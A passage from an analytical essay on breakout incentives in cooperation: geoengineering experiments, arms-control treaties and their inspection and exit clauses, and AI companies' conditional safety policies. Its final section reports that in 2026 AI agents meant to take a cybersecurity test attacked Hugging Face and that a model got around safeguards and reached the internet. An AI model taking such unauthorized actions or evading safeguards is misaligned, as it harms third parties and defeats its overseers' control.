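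Payments also often failed to happen in the earlier rounds with only two teams, where the single payer had nobody to coordinate with or rely on to pay instead. Theory predicted a payment in every round, but payments took place in only 29 percent of rounds with free-form offers and 48 percent with structured ones. Many of the free-form offers were too low. Only 21 percent of those made to the team wanting more cooling would have left both sides at least as well off, and the receivers accepted only 43 percent of these. Under the structured procedure, 76 percent of offers were good for both sides, and receivers accepted 81 percent of them.

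There was enough money to pay the free-drivers, as in Bakalova and Belaia's model, but the parties still failed to reach most of the available deals. Ghidoni and colleagues find little evidence that confusion or small stakes explain this. They attribute the advantage of the structured procedure mainly to its short list of possible offers, so negotiators might benefit from agreeing on a few standard terms before they discuss who pays whom.

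The experiment differed from diplomacy in two ways that push the result in opposite directions. Teams could not talk to one another, and discussion might have saved some of the failed deals. But the computer enforced every accepted offer, while a real government could take the money and still cool the planet.

### Does the cheap option reduce other efforts?

In the models, cheap geoengineering could either weaken or strengthen countries' efforts to cut emissions. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues tested this in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (2022), an online experiment with 120 students in groups of three. In each of fifteen rounds, players divided 100 units of money between themselves and a fund that reduced everyone's losses from a disaster. From round six, 57 of the players also had a second stage, in which each could choose a level of geoengineering for free,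 and the highest level anyone chose applied to the whole group. Players wanted different levels, and even the best level could not prevent all the losses.

| Average contribution to the fund | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering never available | 47.7 | 32.6 |
| Geoengineering available from round 6 | 48.1 | 41.0 |

Players with the cheap option did not reduce their effort more than players without it. Contributions fell in both treatments, as they usually do in such games, but they fell less when players could use geoengineering. Part of this difference may come from the rule change itself, since a new game in round six could have revived players' interest. Free-driving also occurred in a separate sample, where players chose 25 percent more geoengineering than was best for the group. In about four-fifths of cases, the player who wanted the most was responsible.

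This result fits the anti-driver incentive, in which countries cut emissions so that the free-driver will want less cooling. The fear behind this incentive is clearer in a later experiment.

### A dangerous option that any player can use

In *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023) had 104 people play a game in groups of four. In the simplest version, each player starts with 50 tokens. Each token a player contributes protects 1 percent of what all four have left, so 100 tokens protect everything. If each player contributes 25, each keeps 25. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute 25 each would keep 75 percent of 50, or 37.5, so the temptation to free-ride is strong. In equilibrium, each player contributes only 10 and keeps 40 percent of the remaining 40, or 16.

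For 48 of the players, any group that fell short of 100 tokens moved to a second stage in which a single member could deploy a risky technology on behalf of everyone. All the remaining tokens were safe if it succeeded, but everyone lost everything if it failed. Players knew the chance of success before they contributed.

A player who cares only about average earnings should deploy the technology only if its chance of success is greater than the share of tokens already protected. At the equilibrium contributions of 40 tokens, nobody should therefore want to use a technology with a 30 percent chance of success. If the chance is 50 or 90 percent, players should contribute nothing and deploy the technology. The predictions below cover groups with equal and unequal endowments, although the model gives no clear answer for the most unequal groups at 50 percent.

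| Chance that the technology succeeds | Predicted group contribution | Actual group contribution | Groups that reached 100 tokens | Players who deployed when they could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technology | 40–50 | 78 | 8% | – |
| 90% | 0 | 65 | 8% | 80% |
| 50% | 0 | 93 | 36% | 15% |
| 30% | 40–50 | 92 | 33% | 3% |
| 10% | 40–50 | 95 | 39% | 7% |

The technology increased contributions in every case except the safest one, where they fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model predicted a fall or no change.

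Cherry and colleagues suspect that players feared a rogue member of their group, and the last column shows that this fear had some basis. At a 10 percent chance of success, deploying was a terrible choice for almost any group that had contributed as much as these had, but 7 percent of players deployed. If each of four members independently has a 7 percent chance of deploying, the chance that at least one does is about 25 percent. A group that had protected 80 percent of its tokens would then expect to keep about 63 percent of them. Reaching 100 tokens removed this danger, so it was worth more than it was in the model.

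Subgame perfection rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out. In this experiment, a few players carried one out against their own interest, and the others seem to have prepared for it. This gives some support to Millard-Ball's idea that fear of deployment can sustain cooperation, but it is unclear whether governments would make the same mistake as often as students playing for about $20. The 7 percent also represents only six decisions.

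Players had no agreement to join or leave, so the experiment does not show that fear keeps members in one. If one player had been able to leave first, the extra contributions that players made out of fear might have made free-riding more attractive, as in Finus and Furini's model. The experimenters also reshuffled the groups every round, so players could not build trust or punish a free-rider.

### A harmless option that leaders still refused

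Fear seems to matter in these results, because a free option that could do no harm had no such effect. In the main game in *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024), four "citizens" each started with 100 tokens, worth a cent each, and would lose everything in a disaster unless they contributed 160 tokens between them. A fifth player, the "policymaker", started with 60 tokens and could use geoengineering for free. Geoengineering had a 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent chance of preventing the disaster entirely, and otherwise changed nothing. The citizens knew whether the policymaker had used it, but not its chance of success.

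The citizens contributed about as much whether or not the policymaker used geoengineering. Contributing was sensible on average, because each citizen was sure to keep 60 tokens if all four contributed 40, whereas relying on a technology with an average success rate of 50 percent had an expected payoff of 50. In a second version, citizens contributed about 50 tokens each in every treatment, even when they did not know the possible chances of success.

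When geoengineering had a 90 percent chance of success, 99 percent of the players acting as policymakers used it. At 10 percent, only 39 percent did, although it was free and could only help. Andrews and colleagues conclude that policymakers withheld it because they feared, wrongly, that citizens would then make less effort. The players were individuals recruited online for small sums, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how governments would act. But the mistake is relevant to any agreement, because a party that wrongly expects its partners to do less may give up a useful measure or the agreement itself.

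### Does a shared danger hold people together?

The citizens faced a trust dilemma. If the other three contributed 40 tokens each, the fourth did best by also contributing 40, because otherwise all of them lost everything. It was also an equilibrium for all four to contribute nothing, since no citizen could supply the required 160 tokens alone. In the risky-technology experiment, damage fell gradually as contributions rose, so a player could free-ride without ruining the group. Only 8 percent of groups without the technology reached full protection. The two games differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that people cooperate better against a danger when one party's failure to contribute would bring disaster on everyone, including that party.

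This depends on knowing how much effort is enough. Suppose ten countries must supply 100 units of effort to avoid a disaster that would cost each of them 30, and each unit costs 1 to supply. If each supplies 10, no country gains by stopping, because it would save 10 and lose 30. But suppose the required effort could be anywhere between 50 and 150, with equal probability. One more unit then reduces the chance of disaster by at most 1 percentage point, which is worth 0.3 to the country that pays 1 for it. Every country therefore supplies nothing and disaster is certain, even though supplying 15 each would have prevented it at half the cost of the disaster.

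Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), with players in groups of ten. Players usually avoided catastrophe when they knew the threshold for it, but failed when they knew only the range in which the threshold lay. Uncertainty about the catastrophe's severity made little difference as long as they knew the threshold.

Their later experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), found that behaviour changes sharply once uncertainty about the threshold falls below a certain level. In the example above, that level is a range 30 units wide. If the range is narrower, an extra unit reduces the chance of disaster by more than one in thirty, so it is worth more than it costs. Research that narrows the range from 100 units to 50 would not change what any country does, but narrowing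 it from 50 to 20 could make full cooperation stable.

Agreements on AI that rely on fear of a shared disaster face a serious difficulty, because real developers, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, do not know the level of capability at which development becomes dangerous. The experiments suggest that showing developers where the danger begins may do more for an agreement than convincing them that a disaster would be terrible. The comparison is imperfect because the players in these experiments had to pay to stay safe, whereas AI developers would have to hold back from something profitable.

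### Role-play exercises on AI races

None of these games rewards the party that moves first, so they do not test the predictions about races. Some of the same behaviour could still occur in races. The teams in Bologna did worst when each team's best choice depended on guesses about the others, which is always true in a close race. If a few players will use a dangerous technology against their own interest, even payoffs that favour restraint may not prevent every breakout.

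Role-play exercises come closer to the subject than experiments but provide weaker evidence. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and technology companies developing increasingly powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races repeatedly destabilized the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity was another recurring concern, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game.

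The agreements are interesting because players who followed their incentives in a one-off prisoner's dilemma would not reach them. But the agreements don't show that a real race is a trust dilemma. Players can talk at length, may enjoy making a deal, and will not have to live under a rival's government if the deal fails. In an experiment, researchers can change one rule, keep the others fixed and compare what people do. Role-play exercises lack this comparison, and their facilitators influence the results by deciding what the players' actions achieve. If agreements break down in game after game, the cause may be the players' incentives or the design of the game.

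Such exercises are more useful for finding moves that the models leave out. The prominence of cybersecurity suggests one such move, which is stealing the leader's work. A laggard that could steal the newest discoveries would have much less reason to accept Stafford and Trager's pact, which would give it only older ones.

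## The record of treaties that a party could break out of

Treaties involve far higher stakes than laboratory games, but nobody varies their terms one at a time to see what happens. The five treaties compared here limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, battleships, nuclear weapons, biological weapons and missile defences. In each case, at least one party could have gone ahead alone.

| Treaty | Who could act alone | Cost and visibility of the step | Time to respond | Membership | Compliance |
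|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | any country with a chemical industry | cheap; visible in trade and, later, in the air | years, because the damage builds up slowly | nearly every country; none has left | very good, with one large breach in China in the 2010s |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | the five main naval powers | very expensive; hard to hide | years, because battleships were slow to build | all five, until Japan ended it | good on the number of large ships, with some cheating on size |
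| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | states with a nuclear industry | expensive; partly hidden | months to years | about 190 states; North Korea left, and three nuclear-armed states never joined | mostly good; Iraq and North Korea cheated |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | any state with modern laboratories | cheap; easy to hide | possibly none before an attack | 189 states; none has left | a huge secret Soviet programme |
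| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | the United States and the Soviet Union | very expensive; visible to satellites | years | both, until the United States left in 2002 | good, apart from one forbidden Soviet radar |

### Slow steps that everyone could see

In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to stop a race to build battleships. The treaty capped the total tonnage of each navy's large warships, as well as the size of individual ships and their guns. Japan's tonnage cap was three-fifths of the cap for Britain or the United States.

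The treaty had no inspections, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why it didn't need any. Shipyards built these enormous ships in the open and took years to finish each one, so spies and newspapers could follow the work and rivals had plenty of time to start ships of their own. A navy could hide a small excess in tonnage, but that made little difference to the balance of power.

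After about 14 years, any party could end the treaty by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed for all five powers at the end of 1936. The other navies had little reason to keep to their limits while Japan built freely, so the threat to abandon the treaty if anyone left was credible, unlike the corresponding threat in the ten-country pollution game. It still did not deter Japan, because the Japanese government had come to prefer a naval arms race to permanent inferiority.

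While the treaty lasted, the powers spent less on large warships but carried on arming in other ways.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only very limited defences against each other's long-range missiles. Each side had reason to fear the other's defences, because a country with good ones might strike first and then stop the weakened retaliation. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) uses the negotiations to show that a government can pursue disarmament, stability and its own advantage in the same treaty. According to Coe and Vaynman, Maurer stresses that the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead.

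A missile shield needs very large radars, which take years to build and are easy to see from space. In 1983, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building one near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the breach only in 1989. The United States complained throughout but stayed in the treaty, which it could do safely because one radar was not enough for a missile shield.

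The United States left the ABM Treaty because of third parties. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, saying that the treaty kept the country from defending itself against missiles from terrorists and "rogue" states. Russia responded by abandoning START II, an arms treaty that had never come into force, but no arms race immediately followed. Russia had more than enough missiles to overwhelm any missile defense the United States could build soon, and the two presidents had signed a new treaty on nuclear warheads only weeks earlier.

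### Steps that a state could hide

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

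No country has left this convention, but that is weak evidence that it works well, because a state that can cheat without much risk of discovery has no reason to leave. Staying also lets it avoid the attention that a withdrawal would attract.

The secret Soviet biological weapons programme did not restart an arms race. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, and a new one would have added little to its nuclear deterrent. The winner's advantage from biological weapons was low between these two rivals, so even massive cheating did not force a response. The outcome could have been very different if the hidden weapon had been decisive.

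The Non-Proliferation Treaty adds inspections, carried out by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognized nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three are now thought to have nuclear weapons. The treaty survived, although one determined racer would destroy the agreement in the five-party winner-takes-all example. One plausible reason is that another country's bomb does not end the contest for everyone else. Many members are also allied with a nuclear power, which makes a bomb of their own less valuable.

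North Korea extracted plutonium while it was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It announced its withdrawal in 1993 but suspended it just before the notice period ended. It left in 2003, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, so the other parties had more than three years to stop it. They tried negotiating. An attack would have risked a war in which North Korean artillery could have shelled Seoul. A long response window doesn't help much if the other parties aren't willing to accept the consequences of any response that would work.

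### Making outsiders want to join

The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Countries have an incentive to free-ride on it, as they do with the pollution treaty, yet nearly all of them have joined.

One reason is that the protocol restricts trade with non-members. Members may not sell CFCs to a non-member, or buy CFCs or products containing them from it, unless it can show that it keeps to the limits anyway. A non-member therefore loses more trade as more countries join.

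In the ten-country game, suppose that each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 3.5. A country that leaves a coalition of k members then loses 3.5(k − 1) in trade, while its gain from leaving is (k − 1)(k − 3)/2, as before. The loss is at least as large as the gain for every k up to ten, so the universal agreement is stable. Without trade measures, the largest stable coalition had three members. This result assumes that refusing to trade does the members little harm. If it harmed them a lot, the threat would not be credible.

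Barrett gives the trade measures much of the credit for the protocol's success, but industry also found fairly cheap substitutes for CFCs, and richer members pay into a fund that covers poorer countries' extra costs. Because so few countries stayed out for long, it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has been very good but not perfect. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The six-year delay in detection was tolerable because the ozone layer reacts slowly, but the response window in Gan's agreement on AI is at most a year.

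Trade measures would also be weaker in a race. They deter a country that will still need its trading partners after breaking the rules. A country that expected a decisive lead over its partners would care much less about losing trade with them.

### Why inspections are hard to agree on

The world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces in 2016. Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely agree to arm less, since they could save much of this money and keep the same balance of power. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state that means to comply could let the other side inspect it.

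Their explanation is that the inspections that prove compliance can also expose a state to attack. Inspectors who search a base for banned missiles may learn how to destroy the base, or discover the state's other weaknesses. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating (the *transparency requirement*), but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learned than keep the agreement (the *security requirement*). If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states don't reach an agreement.

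In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state watches while another decides whether to arm in secret. Suppose a lasting peace is worth 100 to the two states together. A war now would give the watcher 69 and the other state 30, or 35 for the other state if it had first armed successfully. Each period of secret work reduces that state's payoff by 0.05, and both states give the next period 0.99 times the weight of the present one. The model's two conditions give the following limits.

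| Chance that one period of secret work succeeds | Chance of detection needed to deter it | Most that inspections may add to the watcher's 69 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 0.55 |
| 15% | 65% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 94% | 0.05 |

The detection figures assume that the watcher relies on its own spies and satellites. They are higher if inspections also give it a military advantage. As a breakout becomes quicker, the watcher has to see more, but the other state can safely show less. This is because a state that could arm quickly has to get more from the agreement to stay in it, which leaves less to keep the watcher from attacking.

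In Coe and Vaynman's model, some agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however quick the breakout and however slow the response. This result depends on inspections costing nothing. Gan counts their cost but leaves out the danger of exposure. A real agreement would have to overcome both the cost and the danger. Coe and Vaynman show in their online appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

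The evidence comes from three periods. The most dramatic case is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his security. Inspectors had good reason to search that office because it had also hidden the weapons programmes. But the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing how inspections could endanger the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

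Between the world wars, the great powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers, so an agreement would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material had become. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

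Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it easier to count missiles without inspectors. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realized that it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors would see its most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty provided for narrower inspections, including the use of a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

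These cases are convincing evidence that the trade-off exists and sometimes decides the outcome, but they do not show how often. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman discuss account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much arming the trade-off explains. The Iraqi case also relies heavily on one historical study. Coe and Vaynman accept its conclusion over the older view that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons.

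The model also assumes that a state caught cheating will suffer for it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The Krasnoyarsk radar case partly fits this description, although the United States had little reason to give up a useful treaty over one radar. The institute also doubts that hostile states will ever limit weapons they consider critical to their goals.

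Better technology could ease the trade-off, and so could a neutral inspector that reports only whether a state is complying. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and the UN's inspectors in Iraq did not keep the CIA out. Coe and Vaynman expect limits on cyber weapons to be harder to check from outside than limits on equally powerful warships, which are large and look nothing like civilian ships. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want to give up the civilian ones.

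### Governments sign the treaties they expect to keep

Comparing how often treaties on slow and fast steps broke down does not isolate the effect of breakout speed, because governments choose which treaties to sign. If they avoid agreements that they expect to fail, the worst cases never enter the record.

In a hypothetical set of 100 possible treaties, 50 restrict slow, visible steps, and 40 of those would hold. The other 50 restrict fast, hidden steps, and 10 of those would hold. Governments sign a treaty if they expect it to hold, and they judge correctly nine times out of ten. They sign 37 treaties on slow steps, of which 36 hold (97 percent), and 13 on fast steps, of which 9 hold (69 percent). The difference is 28 percentage points among signed treaties, compared with 60 among all possible treaties. Much of the effect of breakout speed is missing from the record of signed treaties because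 governments declined to sign most of the treaties that would have failed.

Coe and Vaynman's comparison of ships with aircraft is therefore better evidence than the table of five treaties. The same governments discussed both in the same period, and they signed an agreement on large ships but failed to agree on aircraft. The comparison includes a failed negotiation and holds much else constant.

Enemies sometimes sign treaties too, so selection is not simply a matter of which states are friends. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book by Vaynman, uncertainty caused by a rival's domestic politics, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible.

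Governments also misjudge treaties, or sign them for other reasons. The Biological Weapons Convention covered a step that took few resources and was easy to hide, and its members signed it without requiring inspections. The Montreal Protocol also covered a step that took few resources, but its record is far better. The two treaties differ in how much a party could gain by cheating, how easily others could detect it, and what they could do about it. Five cases are too few to separate these causes.

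### How treaties let members leave

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke surveys the exit clauses of these five treaties and several others. None of the clauses sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They deal mainly with a single member that wants to leave early.

| Agreement | When a member may leave | Notice | Who has used the clause |
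|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | after about 14 years, for any reason | 2 years | Japan |
| Montreal Protocol | after 4 years, for any reason | 1 year | nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | after 3 years, for any reason | 1 year | the United States, twice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | after "extraordinary events" | 6 months | the United States |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | after "extraordinary events" | 3 months | North Korea |
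| Biological Weapons Convention | after "extraordinary events" | 3 months | nobody |

Finke gives a notice period of six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article X sets it at three. In 2003, North Korea claimed that it needed only one more day of notice because it had served the rest in 1993. Many members still do not recognize its withdrawal.

The requirement of extraordinary events is a weak barrier because the departing state decides for itself whether they have occurred. A treaty can leave out an exit clause, as the UN Charter does. Under the international law of treaties, a member then usually has no right to leave, but no court can make it stay. A state can also stop complying without leaving. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. The treaty has since expired.

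Members who stay in a treaty want a long notice period, because it gives them time to prepare for another member's exit. But each member also wants to be able to leave quickly if something changes, and may refuse to sign if it can't. Finke proposes four months for an agreement that limits the computing power used to train AI. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would still have time to stay ahead of an outsider that suddenly began to catch up. Nearly three quarters of 86 international agreements in an earlier study had a longer notice period.

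If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which allowed no early exit, and the disputed withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile and Non-Proliferation treaties. This evidence is weak because the naval treaty limited the most visible weapon of its time, which could also explain its success. Notice periods also restrain only states that leave openly, and the Soviet Union made biological weapons secretly, without giving notice.

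### Solar geoengineering without a treaty

No treaty deals specifically with solar geoengineering, the nearest real case of free-driving. The main international rule is a 2010 decision by members of the UN's biodiversity convention. C&EN's *Countries Agree To Ban Geoengineering* reported it as a ban by more than 190 nations. Under the decision, no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and countries have considered the risks, except for small scientific studies in controlled settings.

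The biodiversity convention's decision on geoengineering is not legally binding, so the word "ban" is too strong. The United States, one of the few countries that could cool the planet alone, is not a member of the convention. Lazard (2026) notes in *Planetary Power* that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on geoengineering and adopted neither. The convention's members took roughly 50 decisions when they met again in Yerevan in October 2026, but Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* mentions none on geoengineering.

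In April 2022, a founder of the small American start-up Make Sunsets burned sulphur in the Mexican state of Baja California Sur, put the gas into a weather balloon bought on Amazon and released it without permission. The amount was far too small to affect the climate. Mexico News Daily reports that nobody tracked or recovered the company's balloons, so the company doesn't know what they did.

In January 2023, Mexico's science council and environment ministry responded with a statement that the country would not allow solar geoengineering experiments (Conacyt, *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México*, 2023). News reports called this a ban, but Carabajal, in *No governance is governance*, more exactly describes it as an announcement that Mexico intended to impose one. The announcement led Make Sunsets to halt its Mexican launches until it could work with the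 government, according to de la Garza's *Why a Startup's Controversial Experiments to Cool the Earth Are on Pause* (2023). The company launched more balloons in 2025 and sold "cooling credits" to pay for them, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026).

One country can therefore protect its own territory fairly easily, but a company can move to another country. Marcus recounts in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that public opposition has also stopped small research projects, including a planned test in Sweden in 2021 and one in California in 2024. These are the easiest cases for a restraint rule, because the projects were small and their backers could not override local objections.

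Stardust Solutions is a more serious effort. Physicists who had worked for the Israeli government founded the company in 2023, and it is developing its own reflective particles and a system for releasing them from aircraft. It had raised $75 million by September 2026 (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026), less than 1 percent of the $8 billion a year that Weitzman cites as the cost of cooling the planet. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported in March that the company planned its first outdoor tests for as early as April. Critics complained that it was moving too fast and disclosing too little about its materials. The 2010 decision does not clearly rule out small commercial tests.

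Interest in geoengineering is growing. In November 2026, Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) described a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders. The same month, the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reported a Harvard researcher's conclusion that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. This agrees with Ricke and colleagues' view that major powers would intervene before a small actor could do much.

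No state has yet tried to cool the planet, so the free-driver prediction has been tested only in the laboratory, and the 2010 decision has never been tested against a government that wanted to go ahead. Stardust hopes to sell its system to governments. If it succeeds, countries could buy a system they cannot develop themselves, and more countries could act alone than the four that Andreoni and colleagues assume. A buyer would still have to keep its aircraft flying for years despite any opposition.

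## The record of AI developers and governments, 2024 to 2026

No treaty limits how fast anyone may develop AI. The leading companies have made promises instead, but each can rewrite its own promises or press ahead alone. Between 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made their promises depend more openly on what their rivals did. Later in 2026, both slowed down anyway, after their AI systems took unauthorized action on the internet.

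### Promises that came to depend on rivals

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would avoid them. If it could not avoid them, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*). The promise made no exception based on what rivals might do.

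AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists members from several countries, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as well as Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. More organizations had joined by February 2025. The first 16 members did not include DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap models surprised its American rivals that winter.

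The companies were to set the thresholds themselves, in consultation with governments. A company could therefore keep its promise by choosing a threshold it didn't expect to cross, so good compliance is as uninformative here as in the UN climate convention. Outsiders could read the frameworks but not watch the training, and a company that broke its promise risked little more than bad publicity. At the time of the follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic argued that governments needed to enforce the transparency of these plans.

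In April 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company wrote in its announcement that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, admit the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the sentence about rivals drew criticism.

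OpenAI itself decides whether the condition about overall risk is met, and the condition is stricter for some dangers than for others. Suppose each of two unsafe systems has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the danger comes from criminals who need only one such system, the second adds almost no risk. If each system could escape control independently, the second raises the risk from 10 to 19 percent. OpenAI could therefore relax its safeguards against misuse after a rival's careless release, but it would have a much weaker case for relaxing those against loss of control.

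Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the old commitment applied whatever other developers did, and attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It says that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The new policy still includes recommendations for the whole industry, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

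What remains of the promise to delay is in an appendix and concerns "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Anthropic's situation | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of every rival | to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All rivals with such models can make that case | to delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
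| The race is close, and some rival cannot make that case | no promise to delay |

The last row covers the situation that the policy's two scenarios leave out. The race models predict the most danger in that situation. Even in the first row, the promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

The second row requires strong evidence about every relevant rival. If there were four, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of providing it, the chance that all four would do so would be 41 percent. A careful rival that kept its safety work secret would also look like a careless one.

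There is a good argument for a conditional promise, though. Rivals could free-ride on a pause that Anthropic was certain to make. A promise to hold back only if they do gives them a reason to hold back, like the mutual pledges in Han and colleagues' model. But this works only if rivals can see what Anthropic is doing and believe it will keep its promise.

The policy gives them little security on that point, because Anthropic's board can change it after consulting a trust that oversees the company, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the change before the day it takes effect. The treaties that countries can leave require three months' to two years' notice. Anthropic has made some of its conduct easier to check by promising regular reports on the risks of its models and outside review of some of those reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still lists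 an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### Pauses that did not wait for anyone

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic's models had caused similar but less severe incidents. Both companies then paused some of their work.

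| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | the attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks | unauthorized actions by AI agents |
| September | OpenAI | training of its most powerful models | a model got around safeguards and reached the internet |
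| November | Anthropic | pretraining of its next model, until at least January | higher standards of safety and security |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Pretraining, the earlier and more expensive stage, trains a model on enormous amounts of data. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the first pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) describe the second. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) describes the other two.

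The first three pauses are easy to explain without any agreement. A company that can't control its agents may harm its customers, face lawsuits or lose its models to thieves. It can reduce these dangers by stopping, whatever its rivals do. In terms of the one-shot models, the danger was above the unilateral threshold for a few weeks. These pauses therefore don't show that either company would keep an agreement to hold back when going ahead seemed safe and profitable.

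The August pauses count against the claim that competition makes every pause impossible. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, and both paused anyway. Each probably lost less ground than it would have by pausing alone, because the pauses came close together and neither company gained much on the other.

### Employees and evaluators

Employees of the leading AI companies also put pressure on their employers. Their public statement had 1,134 signatories, according to a copy of the signatures made on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Almost a quarter of them, 267, were anonymous, which suggests that speaking out carries risks. Employees can't commit their companies to anything, but they can leave, and companies compete hard for them. They also know more than outsiders about what happens during training, so they could expose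 a company that secretly broke its promises.

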